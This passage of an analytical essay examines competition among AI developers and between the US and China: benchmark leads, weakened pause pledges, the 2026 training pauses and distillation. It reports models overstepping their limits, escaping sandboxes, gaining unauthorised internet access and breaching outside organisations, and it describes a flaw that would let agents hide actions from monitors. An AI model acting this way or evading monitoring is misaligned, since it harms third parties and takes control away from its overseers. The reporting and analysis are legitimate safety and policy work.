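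The argument does not work for the nuclear aircraft, because an American nuclear bomber would have done almost nothing to protect the country from a Soviet one. With *k* close to zero, the programme would have been poor insurance even if every report in Aviation Week had been true. It was more reasonable to insure against Soviet missiles, but some American missiles were much better insurance than others. The first Atlas missiles stood on exposed launch pads that a surprise attack could easily destroy. Missiles on Polaris submarines, which the Navy brought into service ahead of schedule in 1960, would probably have survived for use in retaliation.

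Unlike fire insurance, an arms programme can make the danger more likely. The American shielding tests encouraged the Soviet programme they were meant to guard against, so the tests themselves caused part of the risk *r*. A government considering a crash programme should allow for this. It should also decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop, which Groves never did.

### What these cases cannot show

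Historians and journalists remember these programmes largely because something went wrong with them. A collection of such cases can show how races go wrong, but not how often. Suppose governments start 100 crash programmes and ten are mistakes. If every mistake becomes famous but only one in ten of the sound programmes does, the famous cases will be ten mistakes and nine sound programmes. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that over half of all the programmes were mistakes, when the true rate was one in ten.

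Governments have also underestimated their rivals, a mistake that is harder to spot because it leaves no abandoned projects as evidence. The first Soviet atomic bomb came about four years earlier than American intelligence expected. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq found a nuclear weapons programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not grasp its size until one of the programme's senior scientists defected in 1989.

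## How AI developers have behaved under competition

The behaviour of the companies now building advanced AI provides a more direct test of three predictions: that laggards will overtake leaders, that competitors will sacrifice safety for speed, and that they will converge on the same technical approach. The record covers only a few years, and much of it comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in reassuring investors and influencing regulators.

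### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most capable language model for about a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, leading for a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

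These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests, such as sets of programming problems) into one score. A plain average would not work, because few models take every test and the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI instead fits a curve to each benchmark. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *a*, the model's expected score on it is

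1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together from the available results. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent. A model with a capability of 158 should score 69 per cent if the benchmark's slope is 0.1 and 92 per cent if it is 0.3, so a steeper benchmark separates similar models better.

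Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with GPT-5 set at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, that implies a doubling about every four months. A seven-week lead at that rate makes the leader only 1.3 times as capable as its rival, according to the earlier formula for the value of a lead.

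The count of 17 changes also overstates how often companies overtake one another, because it includes cases in which a company replaced its own model. The table shows who held the lead from August 2025, based on Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Leader | Developer | Took the lead | Days in front | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 150.0 | 147–156 |
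| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 150.5 | 147–157 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 153.4 | 151–160 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 154.7 | 152–161 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 155.9 | 154–164 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 157.9 | 155–165 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | still ahead in mid-June | 161.3 | 158–170 |

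Only two of these six changes moved the lead from one company to another. Google took it in November, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. But the margins are much smaller than the uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 155.6, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. Two or three companies are better described as level for most of the year.

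The real leader may also have been a model that the public could not use. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as later writing that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Amodei is right, Anthropic was ahead that spring even though OpenAI led the index.

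Companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download are not far behind those that keep them private. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points; its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking and cyber defence wider, at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch also warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the true gap is larger.

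Unlike in the simplest patent race, small leads have plainly not driven the laggards out. The record looks more like a race with several stages, in which a new method gives everyone another chance. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of March 2025 Google had used the same idea to overtake OpenAI, so the new method kept OpenAI ahead for about six months. Epoch AI notes that all the leaders since 2023 have been American, so these changes of lead are evidence about rivalry between companies, not states.

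### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The best-known evidence that AI companies give up safety for speed is about testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months to examine GPT-4 before its release, but had recently been giving them only days, and that some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

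In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The GPT-4 case fits this, since a company with a lead of about a year could spend six months testing, while one with a lead of seven weeks would fall behind if it did the same. But this comparison covers two AI models and relies largely on unnamed sources. A company that releases smaller updates more often may also need less time to test each one.

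In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, to allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor and Transformer both reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The median leader lasts seven weeks, so a company can seldom be sure that it has a significant lead.

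The policy change is stronger evidence than the reports about testing, because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one, and the new one openly makes the company's caution depend on its lead. It does not prove that Anthropic then took fewer precautions. If the company would have broken the old promise under pressure, the public has lost little except a false sense of security. But the change makes it harder for rivals to rely on Anthropic's restraint, and in a stag hunt players need that reliance to show restraint themselves.

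In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would probably benefit if every developer slowed down together, but that competitors would simply pull ahead of a company that stopped alone (The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026)). A company that would stop if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt, would say this, but so would one that planned to keep going after they stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The statement is therefore not evidence of which game the companies are playing.

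### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then slowed down without an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a delay to its largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August.

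A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

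Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and at the end of August it announced that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, until at least January, but he said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted this delay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

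Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the feedback in which each model speeds up development of the next. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

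Epoch's index gives a rough measure of the progress lost to delays. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress equals 0.4 points, six weeks equals 1.6, and the four months for which Anthropic held Mythos back equal 4.7. Changes of leader in the table raised the top score by an average of 1.9 points. A six-week delay could therefore lose a company first place while making little difference to how capable its models are. The six-week figure overstates the loss, since Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

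### Why they paused

Each of OpenAI's pauses came soon after a model had escaped or attacked something, and these incidents best explain them. The pauses are weak evidence of restraint in competing with rivals. A company whose agents might break into other firms risks lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, so it has selfish reasons to stop until it has fixed the problem.

Regulation did not force either company to stop. Most of the pauses came before the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, and the accord was voluntary. Companies may still have acted with future laws in mind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. It also wrote that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and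 that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that a law binding everyone would remove that disadvantage.

It is harder to tell how far rivals influenced one another. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. But OpenAI's August pause came before the essay, and a new incident caused its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after calling for a slowdown and while OpenAI's training was stopped. The call for slower progress did not stop Anthropic from selling new models, but the timing does not show that it was exploiting its rival's pause, because it must have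 started work on the model long before.

Amodei believes that good conduct spreads through the labour market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices, though he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company trying to lead on safety in this way must also stay near the front, which draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence.

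Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a developer showing restraint without being forced to by an accident. Its selfish purposes included making the model's weights harder to steal, which protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The company had also listed its shares on 19 November, so it may have benefited from a reputation for care. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

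Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos may be better evidence of restraint that went against a developer's own interests, because criminals using it to hack would have hurt other people more than Anthropic. But a shortage of computing power could have led to the same decision, and the estimate of the lead Anthropic gave up comes from Amodei himself.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the November measures but thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how long companies can wait.

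### What outsiders could check

A pause can reassure rivals only if they can tell it happened. The table separates the two companies' own reports from the outside evidence.

| Company's report | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour |
| OpenAI repaired weaknesses in its safeguards | METR and Redwood Research had found several, but had not verified the repairs |
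| OpenAI stopped training for 11 days | Rests on OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January | Its October share prospectus mentions a delay of more than a month, but the dates are its own |
| Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems | Rests on Anthropic's account |

In a pilot review, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood found a serious weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes tests in which the company set agents to attack its new defences. According to The Tribune, the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said they had found no easy way to do this that would also have hidden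 their activity from its monitors.

A prospectus is better evidence than a press release because a company that lies to investors risks prosecution, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic delayed something. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to resume. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

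Outside evaluators working inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic chooses what its long risk reports "include and omit". In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. For a pause to influence OpenAI or Google, METR would also need permission to tell them whether training had stopped.

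### One technical bet

The third prediction is the hardest to test. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of it was for data centres, but these also run online shops and could train other kinds of AI, so it is unclear how much of the total is for large language models. Epoch's index cannot test the prediction either, because it covers only language models.

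Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the industry is on the wrong route. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a large model is trained on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone in some 16,000 waking hours.

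LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens but less than 0.005 per cent for 10,000. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form and plan with those predictions.

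Recent results count against both arguments. In a test called MirrorCode, AI systems work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56 per cent by July 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If errors were independent and permanent, it should have scored close to zero, but models can run their code, find their mistakes and correct them. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture, the top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. This weakens the claim that language models cannot learn about physical objects, although describing how to assemble furniture is easier than assembling it.

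LeCun could reply that these systems are no longer pure predictors of text. Developers now also train them by trial and error and give them images and software tools. This makes it harder to say whether the industry has stuck to one route or gradually changed it. OpenAI's reasoning models were a substantial change, and competition spread the new method quickly.

Better benchmark scores cannot show that the industry was right to choose language models, because developers might have built something better with the same money, and no benchmark includes systems that were never built. If language models failed, that would not prove that competition had misdirected the industry, since companies might have chosen them even without rivals.

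Meta's case comes closer to showing that a race changed what a company works on. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025, Meta spent heavily on a new team to catch up. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at the long-term research laboratory LeCun had founded, but spared the new team. LeCun left soon afterwards. This resembles the theoretical models in which competitors abandon slow projects for quick ones, but a company without rivals might also have cut jobs at a laboratory that earned it little.

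Competition has also helped fund an alternative to language models. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, TechCrunch reported. Investors who expect the large developers to share the language model market have a reason to back a different approach, just as the third researcher has a reason to choose the less popular route. The sum is tiny compared with $725 billion, but a new method may at first need more ideas and fewer data centres.

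Better evidence would come from a comparison like the one Hill and Stein made with publicly funded biologists. If AI researchers in universities and public institutes spread their work over many more approaches than companies do, the race might explain the difference. But these researchers might also avoid large language models because they cannot afford to train them.

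## The gap between the United States and China, and the cost of slowing down

Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes his statement that pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of development, would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than this lead allowed, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. This rule assumes that Chinese developers want what American ones want, and that they would keep up their present speed if the Americans slowed down.

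### Whether China is in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence that China is in one, and that such talk could itself start one. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly objects that the idea of a race obscures how the two countries' goals differ. Private investment drives most American work on AI, while state planning drives most Chinese work. Chinese policymakers have good reason to concentrate on making their own chips and cutting costs, and China leads in physical AI, such as robots.

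China's AI plans mostly concern adoption. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that national programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services. He added that China's armed forces have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, so the focus on adoption does not necessarily make China a harmless competitor.

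President Xi Jinping describes China's aim as cooperation. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own AI abilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Speeches meant to win foreign support, like American speeches about winning, are weak evidence of what a country's laboratories are working on.

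The heads of some Chinese companies sound more like their American rivals. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, that large language models and AGI were a good bet. A source familiar with DeepSeek said the company would otherwise probably be working on self-driving cars. In 2024 Liang warned that China would "forever be a follower" if it could not move from imitation to originality.

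Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore fits the Chinese government better than it fits DeepSeek. But Amodei's limit does not depend on anyone's motives, because a company that matches each American model only to satisfy its customers would still catch up if the Americans stopped.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In one edition of its Capabilities Index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, ten days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. At a rate of 14 points a year, the 7.4-point difference equals a little over six months of progress. Given the uncertainty ranges of the two scores, the gap could be anywhere from about one month to 14, though neither extreme is likely.

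Other recent estimates are close to Epoch's. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind American models in hacking and cyber defence, though Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months.

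The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to copy American models. The Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, which is also widely used, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, so comparing these scores with earlier ones would exaggerate any change in the gap.

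All these figures depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that release dates understate the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its December 2026 analysis of pacing adds two months to the lead to account for this difference.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that a measured gap shows how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. Amodei's limit instead depends on a forecast of how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present position. If American companies stopped tomorrow, Chinese ones might need more than seven months to catch up, because they would soon have nothing newer to copy. They might need less time if they had found a better method of their own.

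### Nine to one or sixteen to one

A lead in computing power lasts until the laggard can make or buy enough chips, while a lead measured in months can disappear quickly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power for AI at about nine to one. The think tank IFP estimates about sixteen to one, a ratio that ChinaTalk uses and that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses about five to one.

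The two main estimates count different things. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, compares the two countries. IFP's figure, as ChinaTalk describes it, compares the leading American developers with the Chinese ones and includes the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. A country's total also includes chips that no leading developer uses, so the two ratios need not match. (80,000 Hours applies the ratio of sixteen to whole countries, which makes the estimates seem to conflict more than they do.)

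Parrack also compares single companies, and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. That would fit a national ratio of nine to one if each country's chips were split evenly among its developers and the United States had about two and a half times as many developers. The national ratio shows how much AI each country could use, but a race to build one very capable model depends more on how much computing power a single developer has.

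Government policy also changes the ratio. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese firms had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought their chips were "probably many years behind".

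### Fast-following in practice

The Americans lead by only seven months despite an advantage of nine or sixteen to one. One explanation is fast-following, in which a laggard makes progress at low cost by learning from the leader. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

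According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an interest in this accusation because it wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, replies that this practice, called distillation, is common throughout the industry and American companies are using the issue to discredit cheaper competitors. She cites Qian, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration to treat every Chinese account on an American service as part of a copying campaign.

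Distillation is only one way to follow a leading developer. ChinaTalk calls the whole process "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save effort. A developer a few months behind can buy training material that has become much cheaper, use methods the leader has already proved, hire people who know those methods, or steal the methods. Epoch AI notes that news of a success can help by itself. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

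However, copying a leader's models may not be enough to overtake it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but the Chinese publication LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap, and that it would be hard to overtake that way. If he is right, a pause by the leader would let its followers catch up, but they would need their own discoveries to go further.

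### What following is worth

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow it. The first figure is close to Epoch's average. The second relies on IFP, which calculates from the sixteen-to-one ratio and the past relationship between computing power and capability that the United States should be about 13 months ahead. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Adding 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13.5.

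Subtracting 6.5 months from IFP's 13 leaves almost the gap that Epoch observes, but this apparent agreement between the two calculations depends on the ratio of computing power. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months implies 3.25 months per doubling. The table applies that rate to the other ratios, then subtracts the observed gap to give the number of months that followers must have recovered.

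| American advantage in computing power | Lead it should produce | Recovered, if the gap is 7 months | Recovered, if the gap is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 months | 0.5 months | none |
| 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The last column matters because ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer than Epoch's estimate. If the gap is nine months, either following the Americans recovers only four of IFP's 13 months, or the Americans would be more than 13 months ahead without it for reasons besides computing power. ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, which fits only the second possibility. The rate for converting computing power into months of lead is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold computing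 advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's rate would make it 11 months.

ChinaTalk admits that direct evidence on distillation is scarce. A small model's gain on one mathematics test is weak evidence of how far copying can advance a developer's best model. Chinese researchers might also be using each chip more efficiently, which would shrink the gap without any copying. ChinaTalk doubts this, because developers with more chips can try more ideas, and the best Chinese techniques soon spread to American companies.

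The estimate could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a company can hide a model's reasoning, but not what the model does when it edits a customer's files or runs tests on the customer's computer. Programming, the skill that matters most for speeding up AI research, is therefore among the hardest to protect.

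Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The claim that copying makes a large difference is fairly well supported, but the figure of 13 to 14 months is much less certain than its precision implies.

### How long a lead would last

If American developers are seven months ahead and slow to half speed, Chinese developers who continue at full speed gain half a month every month and catch up after 14 months. If the Chinese developers slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, they catch up after 28 months. Amodei's limit accounts for only the first case. This is in tension with Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying its models, because if they do, slowing American progress would slow theirs too.

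Amodei could reply that Chinese developers' dependence on copying is temporary. If Anthropic's defences worked perfectly, they would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them. Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead before relying on it, and has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Parrack thinks the present US lead is large enough to allow pacing. By pacing, he means keeping research below top speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies devote to it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He estimates that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast, assuming equally capable models. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of computing power. A company that gave up half its research computing would keep about 70 per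 cent of its speed, and one that used only twice as much as its Chinese counterpart would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

He adds that sprinting has drawbacks too. Failed training runs and the pauses after OpenAI's accidents used up weeks or months, so a steadier pace might be no slower overall. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Meanwhile, the United States could use its remaining chips to run far more AI than China. If China put half its computing power into research and one American project used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

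Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. Four Chinese developers of the size he assumes would together have slightly more computing power than one leading American developer, which would eliminate the difference in speed. He also discusses what would happen if export controls failed.

The American lead has also not grown as fast as Parrack's figures imply. If American research were 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead would grow by nearly six months a year, but it is now close to its average since 2023. If Chinese companies are copying American ones, that would explain it. Copying would support Parrack's claim that slowing down is less of a disadvantage than people fear, but it would also mean that an American company could not count on extending its lead by spending twice as much as a Chinese one.

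ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The loss depends heavily on the size of the cut. At IFP's rate, halving the computing power behind American models would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by 6.5 months, nearly the whole observed gap. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers then had less to copy.

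ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. If copying American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait that much longer for new models to learn from. The true gap might stay the same or even widen. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that the rule would not slow the growth of capabilities. A company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process that most worries Amodei, and a spy could steal a model before its release.

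### The government's case for speed

The Trump administration rejects any slowdown in American AI development. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, although he also called for care with its "bad elements". Sacks said that "every month counts" because the American lead over China is only six to nine months. Bessent argues that keeping that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers are already using.

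This last argument is the strongest, because defenders do benefit from having a model before attackers do. It justifies keeping some lead, but it does not show that every extra month is worth having, particularly if haste produces accidents like OpenAI's. It also applies less to some safety measures than to others. Astral Codex Ten argues that requiring companies to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results would be a small burden. Such rules would barely shorten a lead of several months.

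Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Amodei's warning applies most strongly to a long American pause without Chinese agreement, because China would eventually catch up even if it had no new American work to copy.

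### Whether any lead would feel sufficient

Qian thinks the dispute over months misses the real obstacle. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the worry about China is largely psychological, and that "get ahead first" can always be a reason not to regulate.

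According to Qian, people who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry that China has advantages elsewhere, and many of these worries rest on misleading facts. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and Chinese developers lack advanced chips rather than electricity. Some well-known researchers have returned from America to Chinese companies, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She also thinks that Americans often mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements, much as an earlier generation believed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles.

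If her argument is right, a wider gap would not make Washington more willing to slow down. In November 2026 the gap seemed to be widening, and Trump opposed regulation as firmly as before. But the government might oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry, so this is only weak support for her argument.

The best objection to Qian is that some of the advantages she sets aside may matter even if they never bring China to the frontier. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies, Americans have good reason to worry about China's emphasis on adoption. But this is a weak argument against Parrack's kind of pacing, because companies would go on deploying the models they had.

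A government could also decide in advance how large a lead is enough. If it needed three months to secure its laboratories, it could decide that a lead of seven months was sufficient. Qian reports that the people she met had not made such a decision, but her evidence does not show that they were unable to.

### What the two governments have agreed

An agreement with China could relax Amodei's limit, because neither side would fall behind by slowing down. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that, in their official statements, the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly vocabulary, since the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. *Urgent*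 (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose next round was due that month. AsiaOne's and VOA's accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate round. Both report Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi agreed a human should always be involved in decisions to launch major military operations. VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

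Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the incident channel could function, each government would need a system for making its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. One likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into computers in Australia.

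Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show whether a rival had slowed down. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP responded in August by recommending that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that they are followed. The published commitments do not yet include guidelines or verification.

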